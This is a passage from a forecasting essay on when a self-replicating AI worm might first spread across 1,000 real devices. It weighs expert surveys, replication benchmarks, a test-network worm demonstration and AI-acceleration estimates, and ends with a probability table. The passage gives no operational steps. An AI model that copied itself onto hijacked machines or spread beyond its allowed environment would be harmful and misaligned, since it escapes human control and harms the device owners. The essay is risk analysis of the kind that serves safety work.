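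Halstead and Righetti asked about a different ability in the GovAI survey, namely when AI would reach the point at which a quarter of lone professional hackers could write an elite exploit in three months. The median expert expected this in 2031, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expected it in 2029. In the survey's first wave, the medians were 2032 and 2030.

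The respondents answered between July 2025 and January 2026, before Claude Mythos proved far better than earlier models at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti now say the survey's dates "appear conservative", meaning too late. They don't think AI has met the threshold yet, because nobody had released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards when they wrote. Inside-view forecasts can err in either direction, since Fortinet expected too much within a year and experienced forecasters seem to have expected too little over several years.

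Crossing the GovAI threshold wouldn't necessarily bring a self-hosted AI network closer. A hacker with an elite exploit can write an ordinary worm that enters millions of machines with the same few kilobytes of code, and would have little reason to add gigabytes of weights that run slowly on devices like TV boxes. An AI replicator is more useful to someone who lacks an elite exploit and has to get into each machine through whatever weakness it has. The survey also excluded worms that build botnets and worms that change after release, so its dates are not forecasts for an AI botnet. Progress towards the threshold is still relevant, because a model that can write exploits will probably be better at breaking into individual machines too.

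The boldest forecast in this group is the LessWrong commenter's 80 percent chance of an AI worm by the end of 2027. A single small worm would be enough for that forecast to come true. It is still hard to reconcile with the 10 percent estimate from the historical cases, unless AI is moving much faster than earlier technologies did or most worms would die out before reaching 1,000 machines, both of which are possible.

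### Whether AI will shorten the wait

The historical forecast's weakest assumption is that a year brings as much change today as it did in the 1980s or 2000s. Broadband took about five years to spread from 3 percent of American homes to 33 percent, but anyone can download a better open-weight model on the day it is released.

Measured progress on replication has been fast. In spring 2025, Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks that a self-replicating AI might need to do. They concluded that none posed a credible threat of replicating, although the models succeeded at many components. About 14 months later, Guan's worm was spreading across a test network using a model small enough for one GPU. Live Science quotes an expert who considers the trend to be what is new in the Palisade results and notes that OpenAI's models went from 0 to 33 percent within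 a year. By then, according to Air and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model had matched that 33 percent.

General progress seems to be accelerating as well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a November METR study of AI research at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate is for leading models, not the small ones that a home device could run, but small open-weight models have tended to follow the leading ones.

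A forecaster can allow for pace by multiplying the historical rate:

| Speed compared with earlier technologies | Chance by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2030 | Even odds reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10% | 27% | 2036 |
| Twice as fast | 19% | 47% | 2031 |
| Five times as fast | 41% | 79% | 2028 |

Forecasters have no data for choosing the right multiplier. METR's factor of two comes from comparing recent AI progress with slightly older AI progress, so it can't be used to compare AI with routers or Storm. To choose a multiplier, forecasters have to look closely at what caused the earlier delays, which mostly returns them to the inside view.

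After EternalBlue leaked in 2017 and anyone could download it for free, attackers with the skill to use it did so within weeks. The release of a small open-weight model that could spread by itself might lead to attacks just as quickly, if a capable model is the only thing attackers lack. But EternalBlue was a finished tool for breaking into machines, whereas an attacker with a new model would still have to build the harness and get it working on real devices.

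Phones, however, became much more powerful after 2004, and billions more people bought one, but no major phone worm followed. Faster technology didn't change this because phone makers controlled the software and it was easier to trick people into installing malware. Similarly, faster models alone won't give criminals a reason to choose a slow model on hijacked TV boxes over a stolen account for a better one.

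Better models should shorten delays caused by poor planning and coding mistakes, and they may reduce the skill needed to build a harness, but they will have less effect on attackers' motives. A multiplier of two therefore seems more reasonable than one or five. It gives about a one-in-five chance of a confirmed 1,000-machine network by the end of 2027 and nearly even odds by the end of 2030. A small model completing the whole sequence on real household devices with their ordinary passwords would immediately justify a higher multiplier, as would evidence that attackers were losing access to hosted models and starting to run their own.
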